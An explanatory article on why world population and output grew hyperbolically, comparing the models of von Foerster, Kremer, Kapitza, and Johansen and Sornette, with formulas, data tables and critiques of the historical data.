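# Why world population and output grew hyperbolically: the theories of Kremer, Kapitza, Korotayev, and Johansen and Sornette

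## What hyperbolic growth is and what has to be explained

A quantity grows hyperbolically when its yearly increase is proportional to the square of its size, so that its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. World population followed roughly this pattern for most of recorded history. It was about 170 million in the year 1, 900 million in 1800 and 4 billion in 1975, and over that time its growth rate rose from less than 0.05% a year to about 2%. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since. World output, as far as anyone can reconstruct it, grew faster than population, and its growth also accelerated.

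A hyperbolic growth curve reaches infinity on a finite date, an oddity that has attracted physicists and economists since 1960. The economist Michael Kremer later proposed a mechanism in which more people produce more ideas. The physicist Sergei Kapitza, and after him Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, estimated their own dates for when the curve would reach infinity.

### The equation and its solution

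Under exponential growth, each person adds the same amount to the population regardless of its size. The yearly increase, dN/dt, is rN, where N is the population and r is a fixed growth rate, and the solution is N = N₀e^(rt). The doubling time, about 0.69/r, is constant. At 2% a year, a population of any size doubles in about 35 years.

Hyperbolic growth replaces the fixed rate r with a rate proportional to the population itself, N/C:

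dN/dt = N²/C

Dividing both sides by N² shows that the reciprocal of the population, 1/N, falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero at some date, t0. So 1/N = (t0 − t)/C, and turning both sides over gives

N = C/(t0 − t)

The hyperbola constant C equals the population N multiplied by the years left until t0, so its unit is the person-year. The growth rate at any moment is N/C, or 1/(t0 − t), so it is 1% a year with 100 years left, 2% with 50, and 4% with 25.

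N doubles when the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes half the time that remains. A population 200 years from t0 doubles in 100 years, then in 50, then in 25, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 200 years. The date t0 is a finite-time singularity, meaning a date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value. No real population can be infinite, so the formula must fail some time before t0.

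In his 1975 article *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner used a version with round numbers: N = 200 billion/(2025 − t). It gives 1 billion people in 1825, 2 billion in 1925 and 4 billion in 1975, all close to the record. For 2000 it gives 8 billion, but the true figure was about 6 billion. The table compares von Hoerner's values with Kremer's population series, which the economist De Long reprinted in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) with figures up to 2000. The figure for 2000 is a projection and slightly high. The final column is the recorded population multiplied by the years left until 2025. On a perfect hyperbola with von Hoerner's constants, every entry in that column would be 200.

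| Year | Recorded population (millions) | Von Hoerner's formula (millions) | Implied C (billion person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 99 | 344 |
| 1000 | 265 | 195 | 272 |
| 1500 | 425 | 381 | 223 |
| 1750 | 720 | 727 | 198 |
| 1850 | 1,200 | 1,143 | 210 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,600 | 203 |
| 1925 | 1,898 | 2,000 | 190 |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 2,667 | 189 |
| 1975 | 4,079 | 4,000 | 204 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | 8,000 | 157 |

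Between 1750 and 1975, the implied constant stays within about 6% of 200 at every date in the series. The fit is much looser for earlier dates. For 5000 BC, the formula gives 28 million people, while the series has 5 million. That error is modest compared with the more than thirty-thousandfold growth in population in the same series between one million BC and 1975, but it means the hyperbola is only a rough description of prehistory and fits closely only over the last few centuries.

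Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In hyperbolic growth, the reciprocal of the growth rate equals the number of years left until t0, so plotted against time it should form a straight line that reaches zero at t0. They plotted it using 206 population values covering twelve millennia, which they had derived by filtering scattered estimates. The plot was straight for about 290 years of the industrial era, ending some six decades ago, and extending that line gives a t0 of 2026. Before that period they found long stretches of exponential growth and a plateau near 200 million that lasted more than 500 years.

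### Friday, 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, published the first well-known fit in *Science* in November 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual biological assumption that crowding lowers each individual's net contribution to growth. That assumption leads to an S-shaped curve which levels off, and the curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. People, they argued, are different because they communicate. They form coalitions, until humankind as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature, and extra members may make the coalition more effective. So the three let the growth rate rise with population, in proportion to N^(1/k), and obtained

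N = K/(t0 − t)^k

With k = 1 this is the plain hyperbola, and K is the constant C. They had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. A least-squares fit gave K = 179 billion, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, with a root mean square deviation of about 7%. The .87 of a year lands on 13 November, which in 2026 was a Friday. (Their printed doubling time, 0.445 of the time remaining, looks like a slip: their own formula gives 0.50.)

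The authors joked about the result. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the curve puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, well before the universe began. The exact day was also a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday. The estimate has an error of five and a half years either way, so it is too imprecise to specify a day.

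It is harder to tell how serious the rest was. Von Foerster and colleagues held that technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations and would continue to do so, but that crowding would leave our descendants "squeezed to death". Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a deliberate control that would hold families to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and takes it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past trends cannot predict a system able to regulate itself. The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's archive and was less certain that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster always stayed deadpan, defended the article in the letters pages of *Science*, and once drafted a withering reply to a letter that turned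 out to be a joke.

According to Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, demographers objected that the forecast of extinction was exotic, that the formula was suspiciously simple and that it had no underlying model. The objections grew as better data appeared and other researchers reported exponents from 0.7 to 1. The idea of a single worldwide coalition is also hard to reconcile with history. The social scientist Korotayev points out in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* that the people of Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia were hardly in adequate communication with one another before 1500.

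The day passed with about 8.3 billion people alive, according to the United Nations figure cited in DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The 1960 formula already gives 96 billion for the start of 2025.

Accounts of when the formula broke down differ by more than a decade. MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993, and the mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues put the visible divergence in the late 1970s. Both dates fit Kremer's series. After 1960 population overshot the curve, reaching 4.1 billion in 1975 against the formula's 3.6 billion. In the second half of the 1970s its growth rate fell to 1.7% a year, below the 2.0% that the formula required, but population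 stayed above the curve for some fifteen more years, until about 1994.

### Where the long series come from

Kremer compiled the population series from older sources: the ecologist Edward Deevey for the deepest past, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* for most of the time since 10,000 BC, and the United Nations for the twentieth century. Other economists then reused the series, so tests by different authors may share the same errors. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999), for example, uses it with two small changes.

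De Long compared eight long-run population series and found them close together, apart from one estimate for around 5000 BC that was about eight times the rest. He added that this agreement does not make them correct. Von Foerster and colleagues had already thrown out estimates that they suspected of being copied from one another. The early figures are also coarse. Kremer's series has 190 million people in the years 200, 350 and 400, and 360 million in 1200, 1250 and 1300. The growth rate calculated between dates with the same figure is zero, though the real rate may not have been.

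The evidence for output is weaker. De Long used the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of world income per person, which begin in 1820. He found that between then and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. He assumed that the same relation held earlier, estimated income per person before 1820 from the population growth rate, and multiplied by population to get total output.

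De Long's two series are therefore not independent evidence. When population grows hyperbolically, its growth rate is proportional to its size, N, so income per person estimated in this way is a constant plus a term proportional to N. Multiplying by N then puts an N² term into output, whatever people actually produced. Any acceleration of output along with population before 1820 therefore partly reflects De Long's assumption. In another series he holds income per person constant before 1500, but this ties early output even more closely to population by making the two proportional.

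De Long separately adjusted the modern figures for new goods. He reckoned that about three quarters of spending in the 1990s went on goods that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per person since then by four. World output rose about 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with this adjustment, and 59-fold without it.

### Why the growth rate rose, and why it stopped

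The fit after 1750 is close enough to need an explanation, even with data like these. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but for a long time the human population grew faster as it got larger. Then, within a decade or two, that relation stopped holding.

Most explanations of the rise rely on the Malthusian assumption, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, that population rises or falls until income per person returns to a fixed level. Better farming methods then eventually lead to more people at the old standard of living, so technology determines the size of the population. Korotayev gives the example of foraging, which could never have supported more than about 10 million people worldwide because the supply of wild food is limited. Farming raised that limit, and more intensive farming raised it again.

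Technology, unlike land, is what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves it available to everyone else. A plough works one field at a time, but any number of farmers can copy its design. Doubling the population halves the land per person but doesn't reduce the ideas available to each person.

The end of the acceleration coincides with the demographic transition, the shift from high to low death and birth rates. Growth speeds up when death rates fall and slows once birth rates follow. By 1960 medicine, sanitation and better food production had cut death rates in much of the world while birth rates stayed high, which is why population rose above the 1960 curve just before it stopped growing hyperbolically. In Kremer's series growth is fastest between 1965 and 1970, at about 2.1% a year, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*,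 also dates the peak to the 1960s.

James (2026) reports in *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children* that the average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now. He adds that the United Nations projects a fall below the replacement rate, at which each generation just replaces itself, around 2050. The present figure is close to the family size that von Foerster and colleagues wanted their peoplo-stat to enforce. Cohen's explanation to Gibbs was that people chose to have fewer children, and the 1960 equation had no term for that possibility.

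## Kremer: more people produce more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that growth would rise with population, then checked how well the resulting equation fit the data. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the same equation from two economic assumptions: technology limits how large the population can be, and technology advances faster when there are more people. In a fuller version of the model, people have fewer children once they are rich enough, which ends the acceleration.

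### The model step by step

Output, Y, depends on technology, A, on population, p, and on a fixed amount of land. Setting the amount of land to one gives

Y = A·p^α

where α is between 0 and 1. Because α is less than 1, each extra person adds less output than the one before, as more people share the same land. Dividing by p gives income per person:

y = A·p^(α − 1)

The Malthusian assumption holds income at a fixed level, ȳ, and in the simple version of the model population adjusts instantaneously to keep it there. Setting y equal to ȳ and solving for p gives

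p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

Population therefore grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Kremer puts 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land, at about a third, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

For the other half of the model, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people come up with twice as many inventions, and because ideas are nonrival, everyone can use all of them. Technology then grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Multiplying by 1/(1 − α) gives

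growth rate of population = g·p/(1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth with C = (1 − α)/g. Korotayev later simplified the model.

Kremer built on earlier ideas. The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. In 1988 Ronald Lee combined Malthus's theory with Ester Boserup's, which holds that people adopt new methods when their numbers outgrow the old ones. Kremer followed Lee's approach but dropped Boserup's idea that need drives invention. For most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together, whereas invention driven by need should have slowed as incomes rose.

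The model describes the world as a whole, or any region with no outside contact. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was richer, because it could make better use of inventions from elsewhere. Kremer also considers that poor people may invent less, which might explain low research output in China and India. In that case a sudden rise in population could slow invention by making everyone poorer, but only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. In the long run this doesn't happen, because population grows in response to better technology and income stays the same.

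### Separating the effect of people from the effect of ideas

Charles Jones had pointed out in 1992 that technology did not speed up after the Second World War, although population was growing fast. The simple model implies that it should have. Kremer therefore adopted a more general research equation that Jones had proposed:

dA/dt = g·p^ψ·A^φ

The exponent ψ measures how research output responds to the number of people. It is above 1 if people in larger populations specialise and learn from one another, and below 1 if they mostly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much existing technology helps in finding more. In the simple model both equal 1. Dividing by A, and using the Malthusian condition to replace A with p, makes the growth rate of population proportional to

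p^(ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ))

A plain hyperbola requires ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ) to be about 1, and many pairs of ψ and φ meet that condition. If α is two thirds, one such pair is ψ = 0 and φ = 4, which would mean that the growth of technology depends on existing technology and not on the number of people. Kremer uses modern data to rule this out. If φ were 4, the doubling of technology since the war would have made its growth rate eight times as high. The growth rate rose nowhere near that much, so φ is at most 1 and ψ must be about 1 or more.

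To determine both exponents, Kremer adds a condition from the modern economy. When population grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at the rate ψn/(1 − φ). If technology grows 2% a year and population grows 1%, then ψ = 2(1 − φ). Substituting this into the hyperbola condition gives (5/3)(1 − φ) = 1, so φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5. With these values, doubling the number of people multiplies research output by about 2.3, while doubling the level of technology multiplies it by about 1.3. The calculation assumes that the same exponents apply to foragers and to industrial laboratories.

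### Why the acceleration stopped

Population cannot adjust at once, because people can only have children so fast. In the full model, population growth depends on income. It is negative at very low incomes, rises with income up to some level y*, and falls beyond that. Kremer takes the reasons for the fall from other economists: higher wages mean parents give up more income when they spend time on children, women's time in particular becomes more valuable, and people get more education.

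For income to stay constant, population has to grow at g·p/(1 − α). When the population is small, this rate is tiny, and an income barely above ȳ is enough to produce it. As the population grows, the required rate rises and takes a higher income to produce, so income rises slowly over the centuries. Eventually the required rate exceeds the fastest growth that people will produce at any income. Technology then raises income faster than population growth can lower it, income passes y*, and birth rates fall. With the coefficient that Kremer estimated from the historical record, a population of 4 billion would have to grow by 2.1% a year to hold income constant, which is about the highest rate the world has ever reached.

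Prosperity therefore ends the acceleration, whereas von Foerster and colleagues had expected crowding to end it. If φ is below 1, technology's long-run growth rate is proportional to the population growth rate, n, so slower population growth eventually slows technological growth too.

Kremer assumes that fertility falls above y*, citing surveys of fertility research, and leaves quantitative modelling of the demographic transition to others. Jones later used a related model to account for thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a steep rise. In that model too, more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people, but better institutions for promoting innovation also have a central role.

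### The regression of growth on population

If the simple model is right, a plot of the growth rate against population should be a straight line through the origin. Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more growth a year, with a standard error of 0.026. The intercept was indistinguishable from zero, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. The slope implies C = 1/0.00524, or about 191 billion person-years, which is between von Foerster's 179 billion and the roughly 200 billion implied by the record since 1750. When Kremer let the exponent on population vary, his estimates of it ranged from 0.91 to 1.43.

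The R² is less impressive than it looks, because growth was so slow before 1750 that nearly all the variation comes from the last few periods. Starting from the 4 million people in Kremer's series for 10,000 BC, the fitted equation gives about 5 million in the year 1, while the series has 170 million. The equation underestimates growth by only about 0.035 percentage points a year, too little to lower the R² much, but over 10,000 years the error compounds to a factor of more than thirty.

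The relation is also weaker in some subsamples. Kremer gave every period equal weight, extended the sample one date at a time, and found that population was a significant predictor from 4000 BC until Rome began to decline. It lost significance again around the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty fell. Kremer replies that averages over short periods are noisier and should count for less. When periods are weighted by length, population is significant at every date after 4000 BC, though the R² for the full sample drops to 0.62. Average population growth over long periods also rose, from 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC to 0.037% from then until the year 1 and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600.

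Kremer argues that random errors in the population data would weaken the evidence for his model. If a population figure is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. Filling gaps in the record by assuming exponential growth would also hide any acceleration. Two other population series, by Edward Deevey and Colin Clark, give coefficients of 0.52 and 0.50, and a third, by John Durand, gives 0.82.

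But the errors may not be random. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined the McEvedy and Jones atlas, Kremer's main source, and judged most of its country estimates before 1500 to be little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones defended their low world total for the year 1, 170 million, by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected. The midpoint of Durand's range for that year is 300 million. With that figure, average growth is 0.043% a year before the year 1 and 0.037% from then until 1600, so growth no longer accelerates between the two periods.

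Ben Garfinkel made the same point in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Fitting the population growth rate to a·p^b, where p is population, with the data up to 1700 then gave a value of b between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. Exponential growth corresponds to b = 0 and Kremer's simple model to b = 1, so the early data fit exponential growth better than Kremer's model. Weighting the periods by length raises b above zero, but mostly because of the very low growth rate for 10,000 to 5000 BC.

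Paul Christiano and David Roodman disagreed with parts of Garfinkel's essay. Christiano argued that growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would mean 13,000-fold growth, far more than anyone believes. But he conceded that the figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the implied earlier growth is about a hundredfold, which is plausible. Roodman, who had modelled long-run growth for the foundation Open Philanthropy, objected that b need not equal 1. Any value above zero still produces a finite-time singularity, and his own estimate, for world output since 10,000 BC, was about 0.55. Garfinkel's range therefore counts against Kremer's strict proportionality but is consistent with a gentler acceleration.

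Garfinkel leans towards a different history, in which growth was slow and irregular until a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution. China had about thirty times Britain's population at the time but made very little technological progress. Much of its earlier growth came from new crops and reclaimed land, which would have to count as new ideas in the model. Kremer's framework allows for the contrast with Britain because population determines the world's total output of ideas over very long periods, while institutions determine which countries do the inventing. This doesn't explain the timing of the Industrial Revolution. Using data that stopped at 1960, Kremer found some statistical evidence of a break in 1800, and suggested that research productivity per person might have risen. If it did, g is not a constant, and population alone does not explain the speed-up.

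### Regions that the rising sea cut off

A second test compares isolated regions instead of using the long time series. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, the rising sea flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If all five began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more people and therefore more inventors, so they should have pulled ahead in technology and then in population density.

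Kremer compared the technology of regions that had been isolated from each other, as it stood in about 1500, just after Columbus reached the Americas. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and the Maya had farming, cities and calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers. According to Kremer, who drew on the scientist Jared Diamond, the Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers, fire-making and handled stone tools, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

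| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated density in 1500 (people per km²) | Density in Kremer's calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | – |

If land area were unrelated to technology, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. The ranking by density is less certain because Tasmania's range includes Australia's figure.

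The last column comes from a calibration in which Kremer started every region at 0.031 people per km² in 10,000 BC and chose the growth coefficient that brings the Old World to 4.85. This required 3.35 percentage points of growth per billion people, about six times the figure from the regression. The close match for Australia and Tasmania is weak support, because the model has them barely growing from an assumed starting density. The Americas are the real test, and the calibrated density there is too low by a factor of six. Kremer notes that with 10 million people in the world in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, and with sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the calibrated American density rises to about 0.2. But the estimate of 0.36 is at the low end of a wide range, and a higher estimate would widen the gap again.

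Land area may also be a proxy for the number of wild plant and animal species that people could domesticate. Diamond (1997) emphasises these species, along with climate and the size and orientation of the continents, in explaining why some continents developed faster. A larger landmass is likely to have more such species, so its people could have started farming earlier, and then developed cities and metalworking, even if the number of inventors made no difference. Five regions are too few to separate the two explanations. Tasmania is the best evidence for Kremer's explanation, because neither Tasmania nor mainland Australia had farming, yet Tasmania, with its smaller population, had simpler tools. Diamond also attributed the Tasmanians' simple technology to their small numbers.

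### Did better technology leave people no richer?

Both of these tests assume the Malthusian half of the model. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested that half by checking whether places with better technology had more people, richer people, or both. They used the number of years since a country's inhabitants took up farming as a proxy for technology, after showing that places that took up farming earlier also had more advanced communications, transport and industry in the years 1 and 1000.

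In 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, a 1% longer farming history was associated with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income per person. Land that was 1% more productive was associated with 0.58% higher density and 0.04% higher income. Only the effects on density were statistically significant. Results for the years 1 and 1000 were similar. With so few countries, though, the margin of error around the 0.16% figure extends to about 0.4%, so a modest effect on income remains possible.

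To test whether farming caused the higher density, Ashraf and Galor used the number of domesticable species native to each region to predict when farming began. In the 96 countries that had the data, the estimated effect on density in 1500 rose to 2.08%. This supports Kremer's assumption that technology determined population. It also strengthens Diamond's explanation of the regional ranking, because it ties density to the local supply of plants and animals.

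The population figures again come from McEvedy and Jones. Guinnane found that they often estimated a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, so a link between farming and density is partly built into the data. Ashraf and Galor also had to split many of the atlas's regions into modern countries, and they gave every country in a region the same density. When Guinnane dropped those countries and repeated the analysis, the effect on density was still significant, but its size changed greatly.

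## Kapitza, Johansen and Sornette: singularities borrowed from physics

Unlike Kremer, who derived the hyperbola from assumptions about farmland and inventors, Sergei Kapitza, a physicist at the Institute for Physical Problems in Moscow, took it as given and asked what would keep it from reaching infinity. In physics, an infinite value usually means that a formula leaves out something that matters only at small scales, and Kapitza thought the missing factor was the length of a human life. He called his 1996 model a phenomenological theory, one that describes how a total behaves without deriving that behavior from its causes.

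Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, focused more on the date of the singularity. They had used similar formulas for earthquakes and stock market crashes, and they treated the date as a rough estimate of when growth would change from one kind to another.

### Kapitza's capped hyperbola

Kapitza treats humanity as a single system, linked by trade, migration and the spread of knowledge. He assumes that its growth is self-similar, meaning that it has no time scale of its own, unlike exponential growth, which has a fixed doubling time. Self-similar growth has to follow a power law, N = C(T1 − t)^a, but self-similarity does not determine the exponent a. Kapitza took a = −1 from the fits by von Foerster and von Hoerner, which makes the yearly increase N²/C. He interpreted the square as the effect of people interacting in pairs, since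 the number of possible pairs grows roughly as N². This interaction stands for all economic, social and biological influences on growth, which he did not try to separate. He later identified the driving factor as information, which people pass on to their children and to one another.

On the plain hyperbola, the yearly increase is C/(T1 − t)², which becomes infinite at T1. With von Hoerner's constants, the population in 2024 would double in less than a year. People cannot reproduce that fast, so Kapitza added the square of a human time scale, τ, to the denominator:

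dN/dt = C/((T1 − t)² + τ²)

Long before T1, τ² makes almost no difference and growth is hyperbolic. At T1 the yearly increase peaks at C/τ², and then it falls again. Adding up the increases gives

N = (C/τ)·arccot((T1 − t)/τ)

The arccot function returns the angle, in radians, whose cotangent is the number in brackets. It rises from 0 in the distant past to π/2 at T1 and approaches π in the far future. Population therefore levels off at πC/τ, twice its size at T1.

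Kapitza's preferred values were C = 186 billion person-years, T1 = 2007 and τ = 42 years. They give a maximum increase of 105 million people a year and a population ceiling of 14 billion. For the distant past, he set a minimum growth rate of one person every τ years. This puts the start of human population growth 4.4 million years ago, close to the 4.5 million years he cited for the separation of human ancestors from other apes.

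### How the forecasts turned out

For 2025, (T1 − t)/τ is −18/42, or about −0.43, and its arccot is 1.976. Multiplying by C/τ, which is 4.43 billion, gives a population of 8.75 billion. The United Nations figure for November 2026 is about 8.3 billion, so the forecast was too high by roughly half a billion. The United Nations' 1992 projection of 8.5 billion was closer.

The model does worse on the growth rate. In the model, growth peaks at 1.7% in 1989, but the actual peak was about 2.1%, in the 1960s. The model's rate for the late 1980s is about right, but by then growth was already declining.

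Changing τ doesn't solve this. Kapitza published several versions of the model:

| τ (years) | Ceiling (billions) | Population in 1990 (billions) | Peak growth rate | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | 5.26 | 1.31% | 1964 |
| 45 | 13 | 5.14 | 1.60% | 1986 |
| 42 | 14 | 5.25 | 1.73% | 1989 |
| 40 | 15 | 5.26 | 1.81% | 1993 |
| 33 | 18 | 5.23 | 2.18% | 2003 |
| 25 | 25 | 5.31 | 2.88% | 2011 |
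| Record | – | 5.29 | about 2.1% | 1960s |

The version that peaks in the right decade peaks far too low, and the one with about the right height peaks some forty years late. All six versions come within about 3% of the 1990 population, yet their ceilings range from 10 to 25 billion. The population figures available in 1996 therefore did very little to narrow down where growth would end.

Kapitza later moved T1 to 2000, raised τ to 45 years and lowered the ceiling to 10–12 billion. The ceiling is twice the population at T1, so a population of 6 billion in 2000 implies 12 billion. With these values the formula gives 7.8 billion for 2023, about 3% less than the World Bank's figure of 8.06 billion.

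Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, argues that neither 2000 nor 2007 fits the record, because 1/N followed a straight line until about 2000, and that line reaches zero around 2030. Kapitza's curve bends away from the hyperbola, which can partly make up for an earlier T1, but it then fits the mid-twentieth century poorly. The 1996 version gives 2.81 billion people for 1950, which is 12% too high, while von Hoerner's uncapped formula is 6% too high.

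### Limits from within

Kapitza concluded that the population system itself, rather than resources, limits population growth. When people ran short of land or food, he argued, they moved elsewhere and growth continued. He cited an estimate that the world could feed 20–25 billion people, and noted that India had about thirty times as many people as Argentina on only 30% more land. He presented his theory as a refutation of Malthus.

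The history of the slowdown partly supports him, since growth slowed first in the developed countries, which were not short of food. But the equation cannot test the claim because it has no term for food, land or income. Resources could not limit growth in the model even if they did in reality. Ashraf and Galor found that more productive land supported denser populations in 1500, which suggests that resources mattered for most of history.

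Golosovsky (2010), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, calls Kapitza's approach the most insightful of the empirical ones, but objects that Kapitza's equation is hard to justify and leaves the reasons for the slowdown obscure. Growth slows in the model because Kapitza added τ². A limit on how fast people can reproduce doesn't explain why growth peaked at 2% a year, because a population in which every couple raises six children triples in a generation, growing by nearly 4% a year. Nor does it explain why couples then chose to have fewer children. Kremer at least attributes the slowdown to rising income, an explanation others can check against data on births.

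### Shrinking periods of history

Kapitza also used the model to explain why historical periods seem to get shorter. On a hyperbola, the time in which population changes noticeably is about equal to the time left until T1. He therefore divided the past 1.6 million years into eleven periods, each about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. The Neolithic lasts 7,000 years, the ancient world 2,500, the Middle Ages 1,000, the modern period 340 and the recent one 125. The last period begins in 1965 and lasts 42 years. Kapitza's rule of thumb is that the time since a period ended is about half the period's length. The Middle Ages, for example, ended 500 years ago.

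Kapitza calculated that about 9 billion people lived in each period, a result that follows from the hyperbolic growth itself. The number of person-years lived between two dates on a hyperbola is C times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the times remaining from each date to the singularity. If that ratio is 2.7, the logarithm is about 1, and every period contains about 186 billion person-years. Dividing by 21 years, Kapitza's figure for the average length of life, gives about 9 billion people.

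The dates of the periods are weak evidence too. Kapitza acknowledged that archaeologists and historians define the periods by technology and social change, which are less objective criteria than population. Historians also know more about recent centuries and divide them more finely, which would make periods appear to shorten even if growth had been exponential.

### Any steady acceleration leads to a singularity

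Johansen and Sornette start from a more general equation than Kapitza's:

dp/dt = r·p^(1+δ)

Here p is population and r·p^δ is its growth rate, so δ is the exponent that Garfinkel called b: 0 for exponential growth and 1 for the plain hyperbola. Roodman's point that any value above zero produces a singularity follows by the same steps as for the hyperbola. The quantity p^(−δ) falls by δr every year and reaches zero at some date t0, which gives

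p = [δ·r·(t0 − t)]^(−1/δ)

With δ = 0.1, doubling the population raises the growth rate by only 7%, but the curve still becomes infinite on a finite date. But that date depends heavily on δ. A population growing at 1% a year is 100 years from the singularity if δ is 1, and 1,000 years from it if δ is 0.1. Clear evidence that growth is accelerating is therefore not enough to date the singularity.

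### Adding waves to the curve

Johansen and Sornette fitted a power law plus a constant to United Nations population estimates from the year 0 to the late 1990s. The best fit had an exponent of −1.9 and a singularity in 2078. That exponent corresponds to δ = 0.53, close to the value of about 0.55 that Roodman later estimated for world output. They report the constant only as approximately zero. If it were exactly zero, the formula would give about 11 million people in the year 0, far below the estimate of about 300 million.

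Johansen and Sornette then added a log-periodic oscillation, a wave whose cycles shorten by a constant ratio as t0 approaches. The formula expresses it as a cosine of the logarithm of t0 − t. Such waves appear in some models of fracture and black-hole formation, and the two thought they might also account for cycles in population. The singularity moved to 2056, the exponent to −1.4, and the typical error fell to about a quarter of its previous size. Each cycle was about 2.7 times shorter than the one before, much like Kapitza's historical periods.

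The improvement is less impressive given how few data there are. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, and the series has at most 19 points, covering only about three and a half cycles. Johansen and Sornette argue that three of the seven should not count as free, because simple equations determine them once the others are known, but those three are still adjusted to fit the data. They also found a peak at nearly the same frequency when they analysed the deviations from the trend, but the trend came from the same fit. As they acknowledge, the population figures for past centuries are also products of statistical smoothing.

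To check the date, they repeated the fit on eight overlapping versions of the series. Seven gave dates between 2043 and 2062, which they summarised as 2052 ± 10. They left out the eighth, which ended in 1970 and gave 2034. Because the versions share most of their points, this range is not a normal margin of error. It also hides a trend, which is clear in the five versions that begin in the year 0:

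| Last date in the series | Estimated singularity | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Adding thirty more years of data moved the estimated date of the singularity 28 years later. If population had still been growing toward a singularity at a fixed date, the estimates should have stabilized and the time left should have shrunk.

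### Output, share prices and a stronger rival

Johansen and Sornette found it remarkable that population, world output and share prices all pointed to about the same date. For output, they fitted De Long's series with the date set at 2040, 2050 and 2060 rather than estimating it, and found all three fits satisfactory.

Johansen and Sornette also fitted the logarithm of output, whereas they fitted population directly. If the logarithm of output follows a power law that goes to infinity, output itself grows far faster than any hyperbola. Similar exponents for the two series therefore describe different kinds of growth. They took logarithms to reduce the effect of inflation and focus on relative changes, but De Long's output figures are already in constant prices.

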